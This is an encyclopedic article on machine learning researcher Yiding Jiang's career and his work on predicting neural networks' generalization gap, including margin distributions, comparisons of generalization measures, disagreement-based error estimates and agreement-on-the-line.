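# Yiding Jiang: education, career and research on generalization in machine learning

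## Education, posts and collaborators

Yiding Jiang is a machine learning researcher who works on generalization, or how well a model performs on examples outside its training data. He earned his undergraduate degree at the University of California, Berkeley, worked as an AI Resident at Google Research, and then did a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University under Zico Kolter, with a dissertation dated 2025. Most of his papers concern neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many values, called parameters, that training gradually adjusts.

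Suppose someone trains a network to tell cats from dogs using 1,000 labelled photographs. If the network then labels all 1,000 correctly, its training accuracy is 100%. If it labels 400 of 500 new photographs correctly, its test accuracy is 80%. The difference of 20 percentage points is the generalization gap. Training accuracy alone can't reveal this gap, because a program that merely stored the 1,000 photographs with their labels would also score 100% on them but could only guess on new ones. Measuring the gap directly requires new photographs that someone has labelled. Jiang has spent a good part of his career studying how well the gap can be estimated without those labels.

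Large networks make the question harder, because many have enough parameters to memorize their training data yet still do well on new data. Vaishnavh Nagarajan, one of Jiang's co-authors, wrote his dissertation, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), on this puzzle. Theorists have tried to solve it with generalization bounds, which are proofs that a network's error on new data cannot exceed some number. These bounds tend to be useless in practice, because an error rate can never exceed 1 and, as lecturers at the University of Washington warn students, the bounds for real networks are rarely below 1.

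Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, which usually follows, the model acts, receives rewards and learns to act in ways that earn more. In *The Era of Exploration*, an essay on his website, Jiang (2025) reduces reinforcement learning to a loop with two steps. The model makes varied attempts, and training then makes the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. If none of the attempts is good, training has nothing to reinforce, which is how he explains why reinforcement learning on language models makes no progress without pretraining first.

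For most of the history of reinforcement learning, researchers trained and tested an agent (the program that acts) in the same game or simulated world. In Jiang's view, this amounts to testing on the training data, so a high score is weak evidence of how the agent would perform in other environments.

### Berkeley and Google Research

Jiang holds a bachelor of science in electrical engineering and computer science from Berkeley, where he worked under Ken Goldberg on robotics and generative models (models that produce new images or shapes). His biography gives no graduation year, but it lists him as a reader for Berkeley's course on efficient algorithms and intractable problems in autumn 2017.

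The robotics work led to *Adversarial Grasp Objects*, a 2019 conference paper by David Wang, David Tseng, Jiang, Goldberg and five others. The word "adversarial" comes from image recognition, where a small, deliberate change to a picture can make a network mislabel it. The Berkeley group applied the idea to solid shapes. An adversarial grasp object looks much like an ordinary object, but a robot gripper is far less likely to hold it securely. The second Berkeley-era research area, generative models, fits a project Jiang lists as City2City. It redraws Google Street View images of one city in the visual style of another.

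He then became an AI Resident at Google Research, a post for people starting out in research. He gives no dates for the residency, but it probably fell between autumn 2018, when his first paper with Samy Bengio, Hossein Mobahi and Dilip Krishnan appeared as a preprint, and the start of his doctorate around 2020.

In that first paper, Jiang, Krishnan, Mobahi and Bengio tried to predict a network's generalization gap from its margins, the distances from data points to the boundary where the predicted class changes. The four then worked with Behnam Neyshabur on *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2020), a large comparison of proposed predictors of the gap. Jiang and Neyshabur contributed equally to the paper. Jiang, Neyshabur, Mobahi and Bengio also helped organise a 2020 competition on the same problem.

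Jiang also worked with Neyshabur, Xingyou Song, Stephen Tu and Yilun Du on how generalization fails in reinforcement learning. Their paper, *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), examines agents whose choices come to depend on observed details that are irrelevant to the task, such as the background scenery in a game.

In the same years, Jiang worked with a different group of colleagues, Chelsea Finn, Shixiang Gu and Kevin Murphy, on *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The agent is hierarchical in that its upper level chooses an instruction in ordinary language and its lower level works out the movements to carry it out. Once the lower level has learned to follow many instructions, it can be reused for new tasks, because the upper level only has to put instructions in sequence. Jiang also released the paper's simulated world,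 the CLEVR-Robot Environment, for researchers who want to combine vision, language and control.

### The doctorate at Carnegie Mellon

Jiang's adviser, Zico Kolter, now heads the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University. On 27 February 2025, Jiang gave a University of Toronto public lecture, *The Current and New Frontiers of Generalization*. The announcement described him as a fifth-year PhD student, so he probably began his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon around autumn 2020.

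A Google PhD Fellowship supported Jiang's research. He was also a research intern at Meta AI Research and at the AI chip maker Cerebras Systems, though he does not say when. At Carnegie Mellon he was a teaching assistant for convex optimization in autumn 2021 and for probabilistic graphical models in autumn 2022.

Kolter was Jiang's closest collaborator. The *Yiding Jiang* page in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists thirteen conference and journal papers from 2022 to 2025, and Kolter co-authored all twelve that appear to be Jiang's. The other, on monitoring electrical equipment, is missing from Jiang's own list and is probably by someone with the same name. Jiang's other co-authors vary by subject.

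Nagarajan and Christina Baek worked with Jiang and Kolter on disagreement, the share of inputs on which two trained networks predict different classes. Measuring disagreement requires no labels, so it might be used to estimate error on unlabelled data. Baek then led a second paper, with Jiang, Aditi Raghunathan and Kolter, on disagreement when the new data differ in kind from the training data.

In their first papers together, Jiang and Allan Zhou worked with Finn, Kolter and others to design networks that take the parameters of other networks as input. Swapping two units in a network's hidden layer, along with all their connections, reorders the parameters but does not change what the network computes, and the design has to respect this symmetry. *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (2023) builds it into the design, so that it does not have to be learned from examples. Finn and Jiang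 also co-wrote a 2022 paper about learning reusable skills, continuing their collaboration from the Google years well into Jiang's doctorate.

In 2024 Zhou and Jiang contributed equally to a paper on selecting pretraining data, written with Zhili Feng, Sadhika Malladi and Kolter. Around the same time, Jiang's reinforcement learning work shifted towards exploration, which is how a learner decides what new experience or data to collect. He had written about exploration in 2023 with Kolter and Roberta Raileanu. Fahim Tajwar worked with him on exploration for language models in 2025, in a group that also included Abitha Thankaraj, Jeff Schneider and Ruslan Salakhutdinov. That year Jiang also worked on safer pretraining with Pratyush Maini, who was first author, Sachin Goyal and several other colleagues.

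Jiang's dissertation, *Quantifying, Understanding, and Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*, is dated 2025 in *Ph.D. Dissertations, Carnegie Mellon University*, a copy of the university's list that omits committees and abstracts. The list also includes 2025 dissertations by Feng, Goyal and Maini, and a 2026 dissertation by Baek.

The Toronto lecture is the closest thing to an outline of the dissertation's argument, assuming that Jiang, who was about to finish his degree, was speaking about his thesis. In the first half, he planned to discuss the limits of current theories of generalization in deep networks and present new ways of evaluating the error. The second half was about exploration as a way to improve generalization, both for agents in changing environments and in the pretraining of language models. This order matches the dissertation's title fairly well, with measurement and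 theory first and improvement last.

### Work and affiliation since 2025

Jiang's most recent paper is *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng et al., 2026), which lists Jiang sixth of ten authors. It deals with tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, such as mathematics problems with a known solution. For each problem, the model has some probability p of answering correctly. Standard reinforcement learning raises the average of p over all the problems. Most other machine learning follows the principle of maximum likelihood, which here would mean raising the average of log p.

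The choice matters because the slope of log p is the slope of p divided by p. A problem that the model solves half the time therefore counts double under maximum likelihood, while one that it solves once in a hundred attempts counts a hundredfold. The two goals are related through a series:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

The first term alone is p − 1, and raising that is the same as raising p. In this sense, standard reinforcement learning is a first approximation to maximum likelihood. Each further term adds the chance that a longer run of attempts all fail, which gives hard problems more influence.

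Nobody can compute p exactly for a language model, so the method uses samples. The model attempts a problem N times and gets it right K times. The standard estimate adds up the adjustments that would make each correct attempt more likely and divides the sum by N, while the new estimate divides it by K. With 16 attempts and one success, that success gets a weight of 1 instead of 1/16. The paper includes a proof that the new estimate, in its basic form, corresponds on average to the first N terms of the series. Extra attempts therefore bring the training goal closer to maximum likelihood, whereas in the standard method they only make the estimate less noisy.

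*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports up to 20 times better efficiency on mathematical reasoning than GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning for language models. This gain applies when the trained model can make repeated attempts and a perfect checker picks out the right answers.

The same paper is the latest evidence of where Jiang works. The version for a workshop at ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference, gives his affiliation as Carnegie Mellon. It does not give his position, and researchers often keep the affiliation under which they did the work, so it could equally reflect his doctorate or a later job. ICML, another large conference, scheduled a talk on the paper for 7 July 2026 and listed Jiang as an author without an affiliation.

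None of these records lists a post that Jiang took up after his doctorate. His homepage biography still describes him as a PhD student, but the newest paper listed there is from 2024, so the biography was probably written before his dissertation.

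## Predicting the generalization gap from a trained network

In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and three colleagues showed that deep networks can learn randomly assigned image labels almost perfectly. Random labels have no pattern that carries over to new images, so the networks had only memorized them. The networks' training loss (the error score that training reduces) was close to zero, which means that a low training loss doesn't show that a network will generalize. During his Google residency, Jiang worked with Bengio and others to find a quantity that would show how well a trained network generalizes.

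### Margins at several layers

Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, started from the margin. A network that classifies images computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. At the boundary between two classes, their scores tie. Nobody can compute an image's distance to that boundary exactly for a deep network, so the paper uses an approximation:

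d(x) ≈ (f_i(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖∇f_i(x) − ∇f_j(x)‖

Here f_i is the score of the correct class and f_j is the highest score among the others. The top of the fraction is the correct class's lead. The bottom, which uses the gradients (∇) of the two scores, is the fastest rate at which that lead can shrink as the image changes. If the correct class leads by 6 points and can lose at most 2 points per unit of change, the boundary is about 3 units away. The estimate assumes this rate is constant up to the boundary. A misclassified image gets a negative distance, and the main analysis excludes such images.

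A network processes an image in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers. One can treat the layers up to any point as a feature extractor and the rest as a classifier of those features, so the same formula gives a margin at every layer. Jiang and his colleagues measured margins at the input and at three evenly spaced hidden layers. Using four layers regardless of the network's depth let them compare shallow networks with deep ones.

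The method divides each distance by the overall spread of the training images at the layer where it is measured, because raw distances can change even when the network's predictions don't. In a common type of network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every prediction the same but makes the distances measured between the two layers ten times larger. The spread is the square root of the sum of the variances of all the numbers in the layer's output.

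Each layer now has thousands of normalized margins, one for each correctly classified training image. The method reduces them to the five numbers of a box plot: the median, the two quartiles, and an upper and a lower "fence" that mark the range of the data apart from outliers. Four layers with five numbers each give 20 statistics, θ₁ to θ₂₀. A linear regression on their logarithms then predicts the gap:

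predicted gap = a₁ log θ₁ + … + a₂₀ log θ₂₀ + b

To find the coefficients, the researchers needed many networks whose gaps they already knew. They trained 216 nine-layer networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, varying the width, the regularization (techniques meant to limit overfitting) and other settings. The gaps ranged from 1 to 35 percentage points. They also trained 216 residual networks on CIFAR-10 and 324 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Residual networks are a deeper design with connections that skip layers.

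Jiang and colleagues fitted the regression on 90% of the networks in a group, tested it on the other 10%, and repeated this ten times. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average gap. R² was 0.90 for the nine-layer networks, 0.81 for the residual networks on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 for those on CIFAR-100. Predictions based on margins from one of the best generalization bounds of the time, measured only at the output, reached 0.70 on the nine-layer networks. They acknowledged that this comparison is a little unfair, because a bound is meant to guarantee a ceiling on the gap, not to estimate it closely.

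The hidden layers mattered most for the residual networks on CIFAR-10, where R² fell from 0.81 to 0.33 when the regression used only the best single layer. R² fell to 0.74 without the normalization and to 0.66 without the logarithms.

These results are strong, but they don't show that coefficients learned from one design would work on another, because the test networks came from the same families as the ones used for fitting. The method also needs labelled test data to measure the true gaps of the networks used in the regression.

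The three groups total 756 networks. Jiang (2019) announced their release as the Deep Model Generalization dataset, or DEMOGEN, in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Neural Networks*, a post on Google's research blog. Other researchers could use the dataset to test their own predictors without first training hundreds of networks.

### Forty measures compared

By 2019, theorists and experimenters had proposed dozens of generalization measures, usually with evidence from only a few networks. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (ICLR 2020), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues compared more than 40 of these measures on the same networks. They varied seven hyperparameters (settings chosen before training): batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimizer, weight decay and width. Three values for each gave 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, and they trained a network on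 CIFAR-10 for every combination. Repeat runs and a second dataset, SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

Training stopped when a network's loss reached 0.01, and the analysis left out any network that never reached it. The DEMOGEN networks were trained without this rule, and some fit their training data much better than others. When networks differ in this way, the training loss can predict the gap, so a measure may seem to predict the gap well only because it tracks the loss.

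The first test was Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which checks whether a measure puts networks in the same order as their gaps. Take four invented networks:

| Network | Depth | Batch size | Gap (points) | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | deep | small | 5 | 2 |
| B | deep | large | 8 | 1 |
| C | shallow | small | 12 | 4 |
| D | shallow | large | 20 | 3 |

The measure orders four of the six pairs correctly (A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D) and reverses the other two (A–B and C–D). Kendall's τ is the number of correct pairs minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total, which here is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. A perfect ordering scores 1, a reversed one −1, and an unrelated one about 0.

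This measure scores 0.33 only because it has picked up depth. The paper therefore adds a second score, Ψ, which compares networks that differ in one hyperparameter at a time and averages the results. The measure scores 1 when only depth changes (A–C and B–D), because it is always right, and −1 when only batch size changes (A–B and C–D), because it is always wrong, so Ψ is 0. Jiang and colleagues calculated that, on their real networks, a measure that tracked depth perfectly and otherwise guessed at random would get a τ of 0.362 but a Ψ of only 0.11.

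The other test, for conditional independence, is also meant to detect when a hyperparameter changes both the measure and the gap, so that the two move together although neither affects the other. It compares networks in pairs. Once the values of certain hyperparameters are known, some uncertainty remains about which network has the larger gap. The test calculates what share of that uncertainty, from 0 to 1, is removed by knowing which network has the higher measure. It repeats the calculation for every choice of up to two hyperparameters and takes the lowest result as the measure's score. If the score is near 0, those hyperparameters may account for the whole correlation.

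Some of the main results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Measure | What it is based on | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, scaled | how small a change to the parameters, relative to their size, can cause 10% training error | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Path norm | products of weights along every route through the network | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Gradient noise | how much the training updates from different batches vary at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
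| PAC-Bayes | the effect of random changes to the parameters, together with their size | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Inverse output margin | how narrowly the correct class wins at the output | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| Parameter count | the size of the network | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Distance from start | how far training moved the parameters | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Spectral bound | how much each layer can stretch its input | −0.537 | −0.434 |

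For comparison, the team also scored the true gap after adding random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. This noisy gap had a Ψ of 0.487, slightly below that of scaled sharpness, but a much higher τ of 0.714. Scaled sharpness also had the best score on the conditional-independence test, though only 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The spectral bound was the most surprising failure. A larger value went with a smaller gap, whichever hyperparameter changed, although in theory it should go with a larger one. The bound still did fairly well on the conditional-independence test, which ignores direction and so scores a consistent negative relationship as highly as an equally consistent positive one.

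The 2018 method combined normalized margins from several layers using fitted coefficients, whereas the comparison covered measures computable from a single network, so the low score for output margins does not show that the 2018 method works poorly. The comparison was also limited, as its authors acknowledged, to fairly small image classifiers of one general type.

### The NeurIPS 2020 competition

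Few groups had the resources to train thousands of networks to test an idea. In *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020) described a contest in which the organisers supplied the networks and the computing power. Entrants submitted code that took a trained network and its training data and returned one number, meant to be larger for networks with larger generalization gaps. According to *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024), the full collection held 550 networks in eight tasks, based on six image datasets. Entrants could download two of the tasks and got feedback on two others from a public leaderboard. The remaining four tasks stayed hidden and decided the result.

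The organisers scored entries with a version of the conditional-independence test, averaged over the tasks. All the networks fitted their training data about equally well, so ranking them by generalization gap was practically the same as ranking them by test accuracy.

*Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (Natekar and Sharma, 2020) described the winning entry, which multiplied two quantities. The first was the Davies–Bouldin index, which compares the spread of each class inside the network with the distance between classes. It is low when, for example, images of cats form a tight cluster far from images of dogs. The second was the network's error rate on blends of two training images from the same class. A network that recognizes two cat photographs but not their average has probably learned details of the individual photographs.

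On the four deciding tasks, the winning measure scored 44.0, 12.6, 9.2 and 25.9, on what appears to be a scale of 0 to 100. It had scored 32.1 on the downloadable SVHN networks but 0.0 on the CIFAR-10 ones. Natekar and Sharma also built on the 2018 paper to enter a measure based on margins for blended images. That measure scored higher than their winning entry on one of the four tasks and lower on the other three.

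In *Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization Metric*, the runners-up, Aithal K, Kashyap and Subramanyam (2021), measured how much a network's output changed when they altered its input images. Both leading teams thus examined how networks respond to variations on their training images, and neither relied on the size of the weights.

*On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (2021) took this idea further by using a generative adversarial network, a program that learns to produce new images resembling its training data, to make an artificial test set with labels. Networks' performance on these images predicted their gaps well enough that the method beat all three top teams by a wide margin on the tasks that involved CIFAR-10 or one common network design. But as *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) points out, this approach doesn't connect generalization to any property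 of the network. It may be useful in practice, but the organisers had mainly hoped for a better theory. Jiang later tried estimating error from the disagreement between two trained networks.

### The case against averages

Two of the competition's organisers, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy, also criticised the 2019 comparison. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to its use of averages. They argued that a measure meant to express a theory of why networks generalize should work across all the conditions the theory covers. A measure that correctly predicts the effect of nine changes to a network but always gets the tenth wrong has an average error of 10%, which hides a failure that might show what is wrong with the theory.

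The team tested 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Each test case compared two settings that differed in one respect, such as network depths of two and three. The team trained ten networks for each setting, which gave 100 pairs, and counted how often the measure wrongly predicted which network had the larger gap. They then judged each measure by its worst case. Every measure had at least one case in which it was wrong every time, whereas a coin flip would be wrong half the time.

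The results are more informative when broken down by hyperparameter. Most of the measures reliably predicted the effect of a larger training set. The effect of depth was much harder to predict, and many measures failed in most of the depth comparisons. Changing the width barely affected the generalization gap. Only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons showed a difference larger than the random variation between runs, and Dziugaite and colleagues discarded the rest. The 2019 study had not filtered its comparisons this way, so some of its width results may partly reflect noise, although its repeat runs gave similar averages.

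The two studies used different networks and settings, so they aren't directly comparable. Some of their average results match, though. In both, path norm and certain sharpness-based measures did well on average, and spectral measures did badly.

Jiang and colleagues had already called their Ψ score only a "small step" towards finding causes. The competition also addressed part of the objection, although its organisers had launched it before the critique appeared. Its score took the lowest result over different sets of known hyperparameters, so a strong result on one set couldn't offset a weak result on another. It still averaged over tasks, however, which can hide large differences between them, as the winner's uneven results show.

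Averages are also defensible when a measure is only needed for choosing between networks, because one failure in thousands of comparisons is a harsh reason to reject it. The worst-case standard makes more sense for judging explanations, as Dziugaite and her colleagues were doing. After finding failures, even they looked for conditions in which each measure could be trusted.

### Where the measures stand now

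Newer work has mostly strengthened the case against these measures. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023), whose title is a reply to Jiang's, concerns how close bounds come to the true error. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, summarize it as showing that no bound can be uniformly tight for networks with far more parameters than training examples.

Zhang and Louis, physicists at Oxford, raised a different problem, which they call fragility. A small change in training may greatly change a measure's value while hardly affecting the network's test error. They demonstrated this with path norm, one of the better performers in 2019, on a 50-layer residual network that classified pictures of clothing. With one standard optimizer, path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With another, Adam, at the same learning rate, it dropped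 to around 0.1 and no longer fell steadily. Reducing Adam's learning rate tenfold raised it back above 100,000. The test error barely changed across the three set-ups.

The PAC-Bayes measure was steadier, but it gave almost the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and the much harder CIFAR-10 photographs. It therefore did not reflect a large difference in how well the networks generalized.

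Zhang and Louis favour an alternative based on the function a network computes instead of its parameters. It starts from the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training data. When this probability is relatively high, the data suit the network's inductive bias, and the test error should be low. The resulting bound ranked the three datasets correctly and followed the fall in error as the training set grew. But it isn't measured on a trained network, and it doesn't account for the optimizer or the features learned during training. It therefore can't distinguish two networks that differ only in how they were trained, which Jiang's margin method was designed to do.

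The position paper forms a chapter of Shuofeng Zhang's Oxford thesis. Zhang (2025), in *Towards a better understanding of generalization measures in deep learning*, proposes that a good measure should ignore changes that leave a network's predictions the same, stay stable under routine changes in training, and respond when the data become harder. The 2018 margin method partly met the first condition by correcting for the scale of each layer. Many popular measures don't meet it. Rescaling a network's parameters can push common measures of flatness, the opposite of sharpness, to almost any value without changing what the network does. On this evidence, a sharpness or path norm measure that scores well in one set of experiments needs further testing before researchers rely on it for a new network.

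## Estimating error without labels

The measures in the previous section are computed from a network and its training data. Another approach also uses new, unlabeled data. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained two networks of the same design on separate sets of examples and found that they made the same prediction on new images about as often as each network was right. This makes it possible to estimate their error without labels.

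There is no obvious reason for the disagreement rate to match the error rate. Two networks that are each wrong on 20% of new images could disagree on anywhere from none of the images, if they make exactly the same mistakes, to 40%, if they are never wrong on the same image. In cases like this, the measured disagreement was close to 20%. The pattern also held for decision trees and other methods that are not neural networks.

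Nakkiran and Bansal found that the rate at which networks agree with each other matches their accuracy only on average. On individual images, the two rates can differ widely. This contradicts a possible explanation they tested, that every network gets the easy images right and guesses at random on the hard ones. If that were true, a network would be as likely to match another network's guess on a hard image as to match the true label.

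### Same data, different seeds

Nakkiran and Bansal's method needs a second labelled training set. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues removed that requirement by training both networks on the same data and changing only the random seed, which controls the network's starting parameters and the order of the training examples. The networks disagreed only slightly less than with separate training sets, although sharing the data would be expected to reduce disagreement much more.

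The team tested residual networks, other convolutional networks and fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Almost all of them fitted their training data perfectly, so their test error was practically the same as their generalization gap. For 18-layer residual networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the averages were:

| What differed between the two networks | Test error | Disagreement |
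|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting parameters | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting parameters only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of examples only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

With shared training data, disagreement underestimated the error by about 3 points in this experiment. In other experiments, the error was up to about 1.3 times the disagreement.

Disagreement also tracked small changes in error as the team varied width, depth and batch size, with R² and Kendall's τ generally above 0.85. These values were high partly because the comparison mixed networks trained with and without data augmentation (extra, altered copies of the training images). Within either group, R² was around 0.7 and τ around 0.6.

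Unlike the 2018 margin method, this one has no coefficients to fit and doesn't require access to a network's parameters. It needs only the network's predictions and those from a second training run.

### Why calibration makes the two rates equal

The same paper includes a proof that disagreement equals error under a condition called calibration. Imagine training a very large number of networks that differ only in their random seeds. For an input x, let h̃ₖ(x) be the share of them that predict class k. Together the networks form an ensemble, and this share is the ensemble's confidence in class k. The ensemble is class-wise calibrated if, for every class k and every confidence q from 0 to 1,

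P(Y = k | h̃ₖ(X) = q) = q

where Y is the true class of the input X. In words, when a share q of the networks choose class k, that class is right for a share q of such inputs. If this holds on the test data, the expected disagreement between two randomly chosen networks equals the expected test error of one.

Suppose a group of inputs has two possible classes, A and B, and on each input 80% of the networks choose A. Two random networks disagree when the first chooses A and the second B, or the reverse. This happens with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Calibration means that A is correct for 80% of the inputs. On those inputs, 20% of the networks are wrong, and on the other 20% of inputs, 80% are wrong. The average error is therefore also 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

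For any other confidence q, both quantities are 2q(1 − q). They match within every group of inputs with the same confidence, so they match over the whole dataset. The result concerns the error of a typical single network. If the networks voted, they would choose A every time and be wrong on only 20% of the inputs.

The proof also works with a weaker condition that averages calibration over the classes. When that condition fails, the gap between disagreement and error can't exceed the ensemble's calibration error, measured in the same averaged way. This limit is loose in practice. In the experiment where only the starting parameters differed, the calibration error was 0.098 and the actual gap was 0.030. The theorem describes an average over many networks, so it doesn't explain why a single pair usually gives a good estimate.

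### Kirsch and Gal's critique

In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) objected that the argument is circular when used to justify an error estimate on new data. Checking that an ensemble is calibrated on those data requires their labels, and anyone with the labels can measure the error directly.

In the two-class example, suppose 80% of the networks still choose A, but A is now right for only 60% of the inputs. Disagreement stays at 0.32 while the error rises to 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44, and this rise can't be detected without labels.

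A user could avoid this check by assuming that an ensemble calibrated on one dataset is calibrated on the next. Kirsch and Gal tested that assumption with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They evaluated the networks on CIFAR-10's test images and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken photographs from the much larger ImageNet collection. This change of source is a distribution shift, a difference between the kind of data a model was trained on and the kind of data it is used on. Calibration was worse on CINIC-10. On both datasets, it also deteriorated as the evaluation included images on which the networks disagreed more, where a user most needs a reliable estimate.

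Some of Kirsch and Gal's results were more favourable to the method. As calibration deteriorated, the gap between disagreement and error levelled off, and error kept rising almost linearly with disagreement. They concluded that the pattern is real but that these calibration measures don't explain it. They also gave a much shorter proof of the theorem.

Jiang and colleagues read a preprint of the critique and added a caveat to the final version of their paper. They conceded that a user who doesn't know that calibration holds would need labelled test data, which "would defeat the purpose" of the method. They still thought users could probably assume calibration when the new data are of the same kind as the training data.

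Their own results under distribution shift were mixed. They trained and tested ImageNet-pretrained networks on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. Disagreement roughly matched error for most combinations of training and test style, but not for networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs. Kirsch and Gal's logical point therefore holds, and the theorem can't guarantee that an estimate on unfamiliar data is accurate. The method is easier to defend as a practical tool. Nagarajan presented it that way in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, as a means of predicting generalization rather than explaining it.

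In *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023) asked why ensembles should be calibrated. They compared the features, or visual patterns, that 20 networks had learned from CIFAR-10. A few features were common and most were rare, networks were more likely to learn the common ones, and the images that networks classified confidently tended to contain fewer features. From this they built a simplified mathematical model in which a network is right if it has learned any of an image's features and otherwise guesses. In this model, agreement stays close to accuracy when rare and common features keep a steady ratio, and this result does not require assuming calibration. The model also predicted that merging classes would not affect the match, while changing the mix of images could. In experiments, agreement stayed 4 to 5 points above accuracy however they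 merged the classes of CIFAR-10. When they sorted the images into five groups by how blue they were, the difference ranged from 5 to 10 points. The training and test images were of the same kind, so the results for the blue groups weaken the earlier suggestion that calibration can be assumed in that situation. The theory assumes the mix of features rather than deriving it from the training process.

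### Agreement-on-the-line

Under distribution shift, raw agreement can be a poor estimate of accuracy. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a way to correct it in *Agreement-on-the-Line*. Miller and colleagues had discovered that if one plots many models' accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on familiar data (the kind they were trained on), the points often fall on a straight line. Finding that line normally takes labelled examples of the shifted data. Baek and her colleagues showed that agreement between pairs of neural networks, plotted the same way, often falls on almost the same line, and finding it this way requires no labels.

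The line appears after a rescaling:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The same slope a and intercept b hold approximately when agreement replaces accuracy on both sides of the equation.

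To estimate accuracy, a user runs several networks on both datasets, calculates how often each pair of networks agrees on each dataset, and fits the line to those agreement rates. Suppose the fit gives a = 0.8 and b = −0.3, and one network is known to be 95% accurate on familiar data. On the rescaled axis, 95% is 1.64, and 0.8 × 1.64 − 0.3 = 1.01, which converts back to an estimated accuracy of about 84% on the shifted data.

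A refined version, ALine-D, also uses how often each network agrees with the others on the shifted data, and solves for all their accuracies at once. It needs at least three networks, but these can be snapshots from a single training run. With snapshots, the estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2, which are re-collected versions of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets.

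With larger collections of separately trained networks, the average errors in percentage points were:

| Shifted data | ALine-D | Thresholded confidence | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 5.98 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.06 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
| fMoW: satellite images from other times and regions | 1.30 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
| RxRx1: cell images from new laboratory batches | 0.27 | 2.97 | 8.69 |
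| Camelyon17: tissue images from another hospital | 5.47 | 11.93 | 6.79 |
| iWildCam: wildlife photographs from new cameras | 4.95 | 12.12 | 7.35 |

Thresholded confidence, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, counts how many of a network's predictions exceed a confidence level chosen on familiar data.

The linear relation did not hold on the last two datasets. On Camelyon17, R² was only 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement. ALine-D was still the best method tested on that dataset, but on iWildCam, averaging the network's confidence did slightly better than ALine-D, with an error of 4.46 points.

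A user can detect this kind of failure without labels, because the agreement rates don't form a line. This weakens Kirsch and Gal's objection here, but the check doesn't catch every failure. On CIFAR-10.2, another remake of CIFAR-10, both relations were almost perfectly straight, but the slope was 0.77 for accuracy and 0.84 for agreement. The estimates were off by 3.9 points, and a user couldn't have detected this from the unlabelled data.

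The match between the two lines is also specific to neural networks. Agreement among random forests and other older classifiers sometimes forms a line, but it differs from the accuracy line. The calibration theorem doesn't explain the match, because it covers only networks produced by one training procedure, while these lines include pairs of networks with different designs.

### Later tests

Two follow-ups extended the relation. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) reports that the linear trends in accuracy and agreement become stronger when networks adjust to the new data during use. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) covers large pretrained models further trained for a specific task. In question answering, language models built on different base models fell on the same line. For models tested on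 corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ALine-D's estimates were off by 5.4% of the true value on average, compared with 17.4% for raw agreement. That comparison excluded corruptions for which the agreement rates were only weakly correlated.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test, comparing ten estimation methods on 29 shifted datasets using 1,444 trained models. It scored each method on how well it ranked the models, from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one. The agreement-on-the-line method was among the four best. It scored above 0.7, the paper's threshold for an effective method, on 20 of the 29 datasets, which was more datasets than any other method.

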